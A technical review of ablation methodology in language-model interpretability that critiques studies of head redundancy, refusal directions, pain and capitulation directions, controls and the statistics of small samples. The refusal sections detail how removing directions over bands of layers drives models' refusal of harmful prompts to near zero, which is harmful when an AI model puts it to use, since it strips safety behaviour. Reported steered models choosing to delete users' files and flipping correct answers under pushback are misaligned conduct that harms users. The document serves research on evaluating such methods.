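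The same calculation works for every pair of heads that share a layer. In the table, L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0.

| Heads | Larger single effect | Smaller single effect | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.732 | −1.512 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.738 | −1.498 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.638 | −1.498 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.638 | −0.738 |

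In all four same-layer pairs, the joint effect matches the smaller single effect almost exactly. In the 11 pairs that span two layers, the joint effect is always larger than either single effect. A software error would explain this difference if switching off a second head in a layer switched the first one back on, so that the "joint" run removed only one head. This is an inference from the numbers, and rerunning the four pairs would settle it.

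The pairs that span layers are easier to interpret. Removing L0H1 together with a head in the next layer gave interactions between −0.31 and −0.44. Rai and Ganguly's other experiments indicate that L0H1 passes information to those heads, and one would expect a mildly negative value from such a serial chain.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses "redundant" in the same way for a model of gene activity. It reports a median redundancy ratio of 0.74 across 20 pairs of features. Removing both features in a pair had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Calling the features redundant is defensible if it means that the two removals do overlapping damage, but the result doesn't show that one feature can replace the other.

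### Shifting a window: the name shortcut

The clearest example of shifting a band of layers comes from an experiment that blocks attention between tokens rather than projecting out a direction. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. They moved every name onto another option's description. On 320 such questions, their fine-tuned version of the model still picked the option with the right name, which now had the wrong description, 66.9 per cent of the time.

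Laya scores each option at a marker token. Khan and colleagues blocked each marker from attending to its option's name, in windows of four layers.

| Layers where markers could not read names | Followed the name (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66.9 | – |
| 12 to 15 | 56.6 | 10.3 |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2 | 50.7 |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0 | 51.9 |
| 18 to 21 | 51.6 | 15.3 |
| all 28 | 3.8 | 63.1 |

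Accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 90 per cent, so the blocking did little general damage on them. Blocking attention to anything other than an option's own name or description, such as the question or the other options, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any window.

Khan and colleagues place the reading of names in layers 14 to 19, the combined range of the two best four-layer windows. But the windows share only layers 16 and 17, and blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points. Blocking four layers together could not have shown this, because it doesn't identify which of them matters.

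No single layer reproduced the full effect of a window, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the model reads the name redundantly across several layers. The interaction between layers gives little support for that. In the 14–17 window, removing the direction at layer 16 alone had an effect of 41.2 points, layer 17 at least 5, and layers 14 and 15 less than 5 each. Unless layer 14 or 15 had an effect in the opposite direction, the single-layer effects add up to at least 46 points, and the joint effect was 50.7. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus that sum, is therefore at most about +4.5 points and may be negative. The result would also be explained without redundancy if several layers each contributed a share, with layer 16 contributing the most.

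In a separate test, Khan and colleagues fitted a probe for whether an option carried the right name, then projected its direction out of the markers in six different bands of four layers. On 160 questions of kinds the probe had not seen, the model followed the name 75.0 per cent of the time both before and after the removal, in every band. But the removal had barely changed the model's scores. The gap between the two competing options moved by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for a random direction, while the gap's standard deviation across questions was 18. Khan and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from this null result, and suggest that the activations hardly vary along the probe's direction.

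### Removing more directions over a wider band

Band tests of refusal vary the number of directions removed as well as the layers. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) covers three model families, represented by Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Nakamura compared each chat model's activations with those of the version before chat training, using the same text formatting for both. Nakamura then ranked directions by how much the two versions differed along them, and projected out the first k over a band from 45 to 70 per cent of the model's depth. The table gives the share of 100 harmful test prompts that the models refused.

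| Directions removed | Llama | Llama, random directions | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | – | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Gemma's refusal rate fell from 0.99 to nearly zero after the removal of one direction.

Removing 20 directions over a wider band, from 30 to 85 per cent of the depth, lowered Llama's refusal rate to 0.00. Nakamura says full collapse in Llama requires this wider band. But removal over the narrower band had already eliminated 87 of the 97 points, so adding roughly ten more layers eliminated at most 10 more. Removing 50 directions over the narrower band lowered the rate almost as far, to 0.03. Nakamura reports no random control for the wider band, and removing 20 random directions over the narrower band lowered refusal by 10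 points, so the wider band's extra effect could be general damage.

The rise from 0.80 to 0.92 between three and five directions is odd, because removing more directions should not normally restore a behaviour. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, even without accounting for both runs using the same prompts. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one of every 70 comparisons. But this step was picked out after the fact as the most surprising of six in the curve, which weakens the evidence. The rebound is probably larger than sampling error, but it would need to be repeated on new prompts before anyone based an explanation on it.

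Nakamura's explanation is that the five directions include a second one that has almost no effect alone and others that have little. But that second direction was already among the three whose removal lowered refusal to 0.80, so the difference must come from also removing the fourth and fifth. Removing either of those alone lowered refusal slightly below the baseline, to 0.94.

The interaction can also be calculated for directions. Removing the first five one at a time lowered refusal by 13, −2, 3, 3 and 3 points, a total of 20, while removing them together lowered it by 5. The resulting interaction of −15 is uncertain because each rate could be off by several points, but it is no evidence that these five can substitute for one another. Such substitution may matter as the number of directions removed rises from five to twenty, where refusal collapses. Testing this would require removing each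 of the other 15 on its own.

The way refusals were counted adds some doubt about the lowest rates. Nakamura counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 15 phrases, so an incoherent answer would usually count as a non-refusal. A language model rechecked 150 of Llama's answers, and its labels matched the phrase count. The recheck covered answers from the intact model and from the removal of three and five directions, but not from the removal of 20 and 50, where refusal nearly vanished.

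### Is one direction enough?

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) projected directions out of the middle third of the layers. They counted a removal as successful only if the answer was coherent and no longer a refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that controls it reliably. Adding directions should strengthen control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 50 prompts in each setting.

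In both models, removing one direction was enough to suppress refusals that come from safety training, but removing five was not enough for refusals that follow an instruction to turn down every request. In Llama, these instructed refusals remained largely intact. In Qwen, the removals changed them but made the answers much less coherent. Directions fitted on safety refusals also had little effect on instructed refusals.

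The conclusion that five directions are too few applies only to the directions Wang and colleagues chose and the layers where they removed them. They fitted the directions for general refusal at the last token of finished answers, so those directions may track whether an answer has refused rather than the earlier decision to refuse. They also report removals over only one band of layers. Layers in the last third could have written the removed component back, and repeating the test with a band that runs to the final layer would check this.

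The result for safety refusals seems to contradict Nakamura's. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and removed directions over overlapping bands of layers, but Wang and colleagues needed to remove only one direction, while Nakamura needed to remove about 20. The difference probably comes from how they chose the directions. Wang and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The top direction on Nakamura's list came from comparing two versions of the model, and its cosine with the harmful-versus-harmless direction was only 0.34 on average. Projecting out a direction with that cosine leaves the harmful-versus-harmless direction with √(1 − 0.34²) = 0.94 of its original length. Nakamura may therefore have needed about 20 directions from the list to cover the single harmful-versus-harmless direction, in which case the number doesn't measure how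 many dimensions refusal has in the model.

A similar effect may explain why principal component analysis (PCA), one of Wang and colleagues' three methods for choosing directions, worked less well on Llama. PCA looks for directions only after subtracting the average difference between the two sets of prompts, which is the difference of means.

### Several independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has several independent directions, not one. They removed directions at every layer and token position rather than over a band. Using a gradient-based search, they found what they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture

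λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

of n perpendicular directions, with no λ below zero and at least one above it. Every direction in the cone affects refusal, both when added and when removed.

Removing one direction can change the component along another, even when the two are perpendicular. For example, if layer 11 uses the component along v to compute what it writes along a perpendicular direction w, removing v after layer 10 also changes the component along w. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter test of independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the model's representation of the other unchanged in later layers. They found several refusal directions that pass this test.

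A model can have several independent refusal directions even if removing one is enough to stop most refusals. If removing any one of them has this effect, the directions behave like switches in series, and the model needs all of them to refuse. Removing two together would then have less effect than the sum of their separate effects (a negative interaction), because a refusal can disappear only once. Spare copies would show the opposite pattern, with refusal surviving each single removal. Finding several independent refusal directions is therefore not evidence that the model encodes refusal redundantly. Wang and colleagues similarly found that different directions, chosen by different methods, controlled safety refusals about equally well.

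### Damage from a wider removal

Removing v over many layers also removes everything else the model carries along v in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues measured part of the effect with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Projecting out the difference-of-means direction for refusal lowered the scores of all seven models they tested, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Projecting out a direction fitted partly to leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged lowered them by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. At least some of the loss therefore came from other content in the difference of means, not from the loss of refusal.

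A random control would not reveal this side effect, because a random direction carries different content. It does help account for the disruption from projecting repeatedly. In Jalal-Kamali's all-layer test, the wording of every answer changed, even when the model still asked a clarifying question. This need not mean serious damage, because one different word early in an answer can change all the words that follow. But it shows that the removal affected answers even where the measured behaviour did not change.

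## What must be ruled out before a drop or a null counts?

Removing a direction can reduce a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept the direction is meant to track. The behaviour can also stay the same because the removal never took effect, or because the intact model hardly showed the behaviour. The most common control, removing a random direction, rules out fewer of these explanations than it seems to.

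### Random directions

In a residual stream with d dimensions, the squared component of an activation h along a random direction averages ‖h‖²/d. For an activation of length 64 in a 4,096-dimensional stream, that is 64²/4,096 = 1. If the same activation has a component of 10 along the fitted direction v, projecting out v removes 100 times as much squared length as projecting out a random direction does on average. If projecting out the random direction then does no harm, this shows only that the model tolerates losing a small component.

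A fairer control removes about as much as v does. Removing a component to its average takes away only its variation, so the control direction should have the same variance as v. Removing it to zero also takes away the average component, so the control should have the same mean square:

mean square = variance + (average component)²

Suppose the component along v has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, so its mean square is 101. If the component along a random direction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it matches v in variance, but its mean square is only 1. Setting it to zero would change the activations far less than setting the component along v to zero.

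One way to construct a match is to start with a random direction a along which activations vary a lot and a random direction b along which they vary little, both at right angles to v and to each other. Turning gradually from a to b changes the variance continuously, so if v's variance lies between theirs, some direction on the way has the same variance as v. For example, suppose the variance is 9 along a, 1 along b and 3 along v, and the components along a and b are uncorrelated. The direction cos(θ)a + sin(θ)b has variance 9cos²θ + sin²θ, which equals 3 at θ = 60°. The same search works for the mean square. It fails if v varies more than every direction at right angles to it, because then no single direction can serve as a match.

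High-variance directions probably carry content, such as the topic or language of the prompt, so removing one may do damage unrelated to v. A researcher therefore needs many of them as controls. An experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, shows how much the number can matter, although it added directions instead of removing them. They had a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B choose between a button that did nothing and one that would relieve its "pain" but cause harm, such as deleting the user's files. Adding a direction fitted on descriptions of pain made the model choose the harmful button more often than adding random directions of the same length. When they pooled ten random directions, the difference was significant for all five harms they tried, with p-values from 0.019 to below 0.0001.

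They then tested 100 random directions individually. The pain direction produced harmful choices 44 per cent of the time and the median random direction 22 per cent, but 22 of the 100 produced them at least as often as the pain direction, which gives a rank-based p-value of 23/101, or about 0.23. The pooled test had shown that the pain direction differed from those ten directions on average, which doesn't make it unusual among random directions. With only ten controls, even a direction that outranked all ten would get a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. On four other choices, with no promise of relief, at most 5 of the 100 matched the pain direction, which is much better evidence that its content mattered.

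### Damage to other abilities

A check on unrelated skills can easily miss a problem, as the same experiment shows. With the pain direction added, the 32B model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without it. It also got 99.6 per cent of simple two-option questions right. But when Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the model named the harmful button both times on 52 per cent of prompts. The intact model always gave opposite answers. The added direction was making the model name the harmful button regardless of the question, and they could only detect this by reversing the question.

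A removal test should include prompts on which the same ability should produce the opposite answer. Radwan's sentiment test, for example, could report accuracy on positive and negative sentences separately. Incoherent answers also need their own count in both runs.

### Directions that failed validation

Another control is to remove a direction that was fitted in the usual way but failed to predict the behaviour on new data. Unlike a random direction, a fitted one tends to pick up wording and other regularities in the prompts. If removing the failed direction changes the behaviour as much as removing the validated one, these regularities could explain both results.

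As a control, a researcher can shuffle the labels that mark which prompts showed the behaviour, fit a new direction to the shuffled data, and remove it from the same model at the same layers and tokens. If removing the direction fitted to the true labels causes a 5-point drop and removing the shuffled-label directions usually causes a 4-point drop, most of the original drop had little to do with the labels. A direction that failed in a different model is a less useful control, because the two models may differ in how well they tolerate any removal.

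### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also change behaviour through a route that the intact model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first entry doesn't affect the output. They call the second entry dormant because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third entry carries x to the output.

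The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) mixes the ignored entry with the dormant one. For x = 4, projecting it out changes the activation from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4), and the output becomes 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0. The output is zero for every other x too, even though removing either the first or the second entry alone leaves the output unchanged. The direction looks indispensable only because the projection turns variation in the ignored entry into a value on the dormant entry that cancels the real signal.

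Makelov and colleagues worked through this example for activation patching, which replaces the component along v with its value from another prompt. They note that the reasoning also applies to subtracting the component. They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used an optimiser to search for the direction that, when patched, would best reverse the model's information about which name came first. They ran the search once in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer.

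The table shows how much of the margin between the right and wrong names disappeared. A value above 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they copied from the other prompt | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Component along only the part that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
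| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the effect mostly depended on a part of the direction that doesn't change the MLP's output. Copying the whole activation had no such effect, so the intact MLP evidently contributed little to this task. The MLP's 3,072 hidden entries feed into a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect its output, which gives the optimiser plenty of irrelevant variation to use. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

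This problem is less likely for directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2, every direction there affected at least one later component, and information from earlier layers at the same token had to pass through the stream to reach later layers. This is reassuring for most removals in this literature, though a direction could still mix a part that later layers barely use with a part that is normally constant.

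### The reply to the dormant-pathway argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later steps ignore, so a faithful direction will often contain an ignored part. In the tiny network, even (0, 0, 1), the entry that carries the signal, seems to fail the check of keeping only the part that the output reads. Patching along that entry from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5, but patching with only the part that the output reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8.

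The counterexample depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at less than unit length. If it is scaled to unit length, the patch gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling would make the discrepancy larger, but scaling shrinks it. But the part of the misleading direction that affects the output lies along the same line, so it also gives 5 after scaling. The check cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network with or without scaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the check. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its hidden layer would swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model.

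Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin because several components usually share a signal, and three with an effect this size could together change the answer. They also found MLP directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed its answers to factual questions, and this effect disappeared without the ignored part.

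A removal test is supposed to show what the intact model relied on, so whether such directions are called an "illusion" matters little for a necessity claim. Wu and colleagues may be right that the directions reveal real structure in a network, but that wouldn't show that the intact model relied on them. Replacing the whole MLP activation is the more useful check because it doesn't require splitting the direction. It could mislead only if the MLP held two signals that normally cancel, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely in so many layers.

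### Which computation caused the drop?

A drop that passes these controls may still not identify what the removed part was doing. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this with attention heads, setting their outputs to zero instead of projecting out directions. Zeroing five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time sums by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. No other type of task lost more than 0.486. A probe could read the type of task from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal output across the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

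This head's output carried general features of the source prompt rather than specifying which operation to perform. When Quirke copied it from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.21. It rose by 1.34 when the source prompt required the same operation as the target, so the effect was not specific to addition. Without this second test, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of the operation.

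Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads across three models that passed the removal, probing and repair tests, but none cleanly transferred a computation. A related test used a residual-stream direction that separated addition from subtraction inside longer expressions such as (a + b) × c. A probe could easily read the operation, but adding the direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way.

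The transfer test behind these negative results may not be sensitive enough. Adding a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised success from 27 to 80 per cent, so the method can work. But the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, which is closer to what the heads had to do in the main experiment. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable representation of the operation.

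The corresponding test for a direction is to replace the activation's component along it with the component from another prompt, then check whether the model's behaviour changes to match that prompt. Repeating the test with source prompts that share the target prompt's operation or answer shows how much the behaviour changes even when that operation or answer stays the same.

### Removing the pain direction

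A null can mislead as easily as a drop. Tagliabue and colleagues tried many ways of removing a pain direction and reported almost no change in behaviour, but some of the removals probably didn't work as intended.

They had fitted the direction in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on control sentences, which covered topics such as fear and anger, from the average on sentences about pain. They then projected out the directions that accounted for half of the variance among the controls. One version of the direction, S1, came from sentences built on a rigid template, and the other, S2, came from more natural sentences. Adding the S2 direction led all 25 models to express distress after neutral prompts.

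To test necessity, they gave the models 100 conversations in which a user gaslit or insulted the model, repeatedly rejected its work, dismissed its personhood or accused it of moral failure. They compared the replies before and after these removals:

| Method | Where it removed the direction | Component remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights, one direction | Every matrix that writes to the residual stream | Zero at every layer |
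| Editing the weights, several directions | The same matrices, using the main directions spanned by the pain vectors from a band of layers | Close to zero |
| Projecting during the run | All layers, bands of layers, or only the layer where they fitted the direction | Not zero; about 60% with a different direction at each layer |

The removal applied to every token in some runs and only to the last token in others. The weight edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − v(vᵀW), so its output has no component along v. This has the same purpose as projecting out one fixed direction everywhere.

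For each model, they compared nine conditions: removing nothing, the pain direction S1, the pain direction S2, both pain directions, fear, negative emotion, both pain directions with fear, both pain directions with negative emotion, and a random direction. When they removed several directions, they also used a random subspace as a control. They describe removing several directions as similar to LEACE, but their method projects out directions taken from the pain vectors, so it lacks LEACE's guarantee.

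In 24 of the 25 models, the replies stayed essentially the same under every method. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. When a user told it that it thought and felt nothing, it replied, "That's a good one!" Such replies appeared in 6 of 100 conversations after removing S1, 17 after removing S2 and 26 after removing both. They never appeared in the intact model or after removing fear, negative emotion or a random direction. The difference is too large to be chance variation between prompts, but the humour was unexpected and appeared in only one model, and a single random direction is a weak control.

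### Did the removal take effect?

An essential check on a null result is to measure how much of the component remains after the removal. Tagliabue and colleagues did this and found that, with a different direction at each layer, the component had fallen by only about 40 per cent. They attribute this to measuring along one direction after removing another. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along a direction u, and the removal projects out a direction v whose cosine with u is c. If the activation has no other content along v, its component along u falls to 1 − c². A fall of 40 per cent therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.63.

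The projection may therefore have removed the direction at each layer while the check measured along a different one, or most of the relevant component may have survived. In either case, nulls from these runs are little evidence that the model doesn't need the direction. A measurement along the removed direction immediately after each projection should give exactly zero, and any other value would indicate a bug. A second measurement just before the next projection would show how much of the component had come back.

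Another check is to run the same code on a direction known to matter. If removing the refusal direction didn't lower refusal rates, a null for the pain direction would not be evidence that the model doesn't need it. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that faults in their implementation could explain the nulls from the projections during the run, and they trust the weight edits more.

The weight edits removed the component, but they had little to change because, as Tagliabue and colleagues point out, the intact models showed no distress. Those models mostly agreed with the user or explained that AI systems lack human feelings. The experiment shows that the models didn't need the component to give those replies, but it doesn't show whether they would need it to express distress. A more informative test would remove the direction on a task the intact models reliably perform, such as completing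 painful sentences ending in "I feel:" with matching words. Performance on that task could drop measurably. Even if it didn't, another direction might carry the same information, which the refit check could test.

### Capitulation under pushback

In *The Pain Axis*, the behaviour was missing from the start. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) measured a behaviour that occurs often in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. A model gives a correct answer, then switches to a wrong one when the user objects, which they call a flip. They tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families on 568 factual questions. The user objected by expressing plain doubt, appealing to an expert, expressing distress or appealing to what other people think, and each of these four forms had five wordings.

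Each direction was fit only on questions where a model flipped after some objections and held firm after others. Within each question, the average activation for holds was subtracted from the average for flips, and these differences were then averaged over questions. The direction was evaluated by AUROC, leaving out one question at a time. AUROC is the chance that a random flip scores higher along the direction than a random hold, so guessing gives 0.5. A direction passed validation if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and also exceeded the mean AUROC from shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations. These criteria were set before any data was collected.

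They then projected the direction out at every layer, following Arditi and colleagues, and measured flips on questions not used for fitting. Removing it could also affect the first answer, so they kept only questions the model initially got right in both runs.

| Model | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Validation | Change in flip rate, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | failed | – |
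| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | failed | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | failed | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | passed | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | passed | not run, to limit costs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | failed | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | failed | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | passed | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen-7B, flips fell by about a quarter, from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. The share of replies that committed to no answer also fell, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, so the model wasn't flipping less because it avoided answering more often. In Llama-8B, 13.3 per cent of replies fell into repetitive loops, both with and without the removal. If those replies never changed, they would shrink any real effect by about an eighth, which is too little to hide a drop like Qwen-7B's.

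Aamir and Bin Adil report no random-direction removal. As evidence that the drop in Qwen-7B came from a specific mechanism, they cite Qwen-1.5B, where removing a direction that failed validation had no significant effect. But the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes −4.8, so the failed direction could have had the same effect as the validated one. Even a precise null would show only that this removal has little effect on Qwen-1.5B. Removing random and shuffled-label directions from Qwen-7B itself would be a much better control.

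The direction may also partly track the form of the objection. Each model saw each form once per question, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different forms. In Qwen-7B, 57 per cent of the attention heads in the first layer separated flips from holds better than their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25 per cent in the middle layers. Heads that early have hardly processed the conversation, so some of this signal probably comes from the words of the objection. Aamir and Bin Adil also fitted a separate direction within each form. These all pointed partly the same way as the main direction, so it is unlikely to track only the form.

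### Does better validation predict a larger effect?

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. Only the best-validated of the three directions had a significant effect, but showing that its effect was larger than the others' requires comparing the deltas with each other.

A 95 per cent interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 2.0 points for Qwen-1.5B, 1.8 for Qwen-7B and 1.7 for Llama-8B. The standard error of the difference between two independent deltas is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

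- Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of 2.7, a ratio of 1.0. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.
- Qwen-7B and Llama-8B differ by 6.2 points with a standard error of 2.5, a ratio of 2.5. Chance would do so a little over 1 per cent of the time.
- Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B differ by 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, a ratio of 1.3.

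These figures treat the models as independent, although the models answered overlapping sets of questions. There is fairly good evidence that the removal had different effects in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. But those models come from different families, so validation strength is only one of many possible reasons. The comparison within the Qwen family is more relevant but inconclusive.

The estimates don't follow the order of the AUROC scores either. Removing the direction that failed validation, in Qwen-1.5B, produced a larger drop than removing the one that narrowly passed, in Llama-8B. With three models, the one with the highest AUROC would also have the largest drop a third of the time by chance. The claim may still be right, and removing a poorly fitted direction would plausibly have less effect. Testing it properly would take many more directions, preferably of varying quality within the same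 model.

### Matching the check to the result

| Result | Explanations still open | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour drops, and removing typical random directions does nothing | The model used v's content, or v simply carried more variance or a larger average | Many random directions with the same variance or mean square, at the same layers and tokens |
| Behaviour drops, and matched random directions do nothing | The model used the concept, or the direction picked up the wording of the prompts | Directions fitted on shuffled labels in the same model, and new prompts with different wording |
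| Behaviour drops along with coherence or accuracy on other tasks | The removal took out something these tasks share, or it broke the model | Separate counts of incoherent answers, and reversed versions of the task |
| Behaviour drops after removal inside an MLP | The MLP normally carries the information, or the removal activated a dormant pathway | Replacing the whole MLP activation, and removing only the part that its output step reads |
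| Behaviour drops, and every control does nothing | v carries the proposed computation, or other context that the task needs | Swapping the component between prompts, with sources that share the operation or the answer |
| Nothing changes, and nobody measured the remaining component | The model doesn't need v, or the removal failed | Measuring along v straight after the removal, and running the same code on a direction known to matter |
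| Nothing changes, and the intact model rarely shows the behaviour | The model doesn't need v, or there was nothing to remove | Prompts on which the intact model shows the behaviour often |
| Nothing changes, the component is gone and the behaviour is common | The model doesn't use v, the information survives elsewhere, or the score is too coarse to register a change | The refit check, removal over more layers, and a continuous score |
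| One direction has a significant effect and another doesn't | The effects differ, or the second estimate is too imprecise to tell | The difference between the two deltas, with its own interval |

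## How many test examples does an ablation delta need?

A delta measured on 20 prompts is an estimate of the ablation's effect on all prompts of that kind, and another 20 prompts would give a different estimate. In the running example, the behaviour fell from 40 of 100 prompts to 30. The reliability of that 10-point drop depends on how many prompts lost the behaviour and how many gained it, which the two rates don't show.

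### The standard error of a paired delta

Both runs use the same prompts, so each prompt has its own difference D. It is −1 if the prompt loses the behaviour under ablation, +1 if it gains it and 0 if nothing changes. A prompt whose outcome differs between the runs is a discordant pair. If a share b of prompts loses the behaviour and a share c gains it, then

- average of D = c − b
- average of D² = b + c
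- variance of D = (b + c) − (b − c)²

Averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the delta is

SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

For any score, the standard error of the ablation delta is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

Suppose ablation lowers the rate of a behaviour from 40 to 30 per cent, with 15 per cent of prompts losing the behaviour and 5 per cent gaining it. The variance of the per-prompt change is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The standard error of the drop is then 3.1 points with 200 prompts, 6.2 with 50, and 9.7 with 20, which is about as large as the drop itself.

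Treating the two runs as separate groups of prompts would give a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45, more than twice the paired variance. Pairing helps because most prompts give the same result in both runs, and those prompts add no noise to the difference. Readers cannot calculate the smaller paired error if a paper reports only "40 per cent and 30 per cent".

If the 20 prompts are a random subsample of a fixed pool of 100, and the goal is only to estimate the delta on that pool, the error is multiplied by √(80/99), which reduces it to 8.8 points. For a claim about the model's behaviour in general, the error is still 9.7 points.

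The exact probability that a subsample of 20 prompts misses the drop altogether is 22 per cent. About 13 per cent of subsamples have exactly as many gains as losses, and another 9 per cent show a rise. A normal curve centred on −10 with a standard error of 9.7 gives only about 15 per cent, because the curve is continuous while the delta moves in steps of 5 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually too small with fewer than a few hundred examples. In the extreme case where no prompt changes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although 20 unchanged prompts are still compatible with as many as 14 per cent of all prompts changing.

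Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, shows the same instability in real paired data from another field. Lin compared ways of choosing the eight frames a model sees before it answers a question about a long video. Of 20,000 random 200-question subsets of a 900-question set, 35.8 per cent gave an effect with the opposite sign to that on the full set. The formula predicts a similar rate. Lin's own frame-choosing method gained 1.2 points on the full set, with a 95 per cent interval of −1.7 to +4.1, which implies a standard error of about 3 points at 200 questions. With that much noise, a true gain of 1.2 points would appear as a loss about a third of the time.

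### Planning for 80 per cent power

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. A delta passes the usual 5 per cent test if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass 80 per cent of the time, the true delta δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, at 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (b + c − δ²) / δ²

Detecting the 10-point drop takes 7.85 × 0.19 / 0.01, or about 150 prompts. Detecting a 5-point drop with the same 20 per cent of prompts changing takes 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

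Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true delta that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time at a given sample size. With 200 prompts and a fifth of the results changing, it is 8.7 points. Lin reports minimum detectable effects of 8.3 to 10.4 points for subsets of 200 questions, while papers in that literature often claim gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred. The minimum detectable effect is larger than the significance threshold. At n = 200, an observed delta of about 6 points is enough to pass the test, but if the true delta is 6 points, the observed delta will fall short about half the time.

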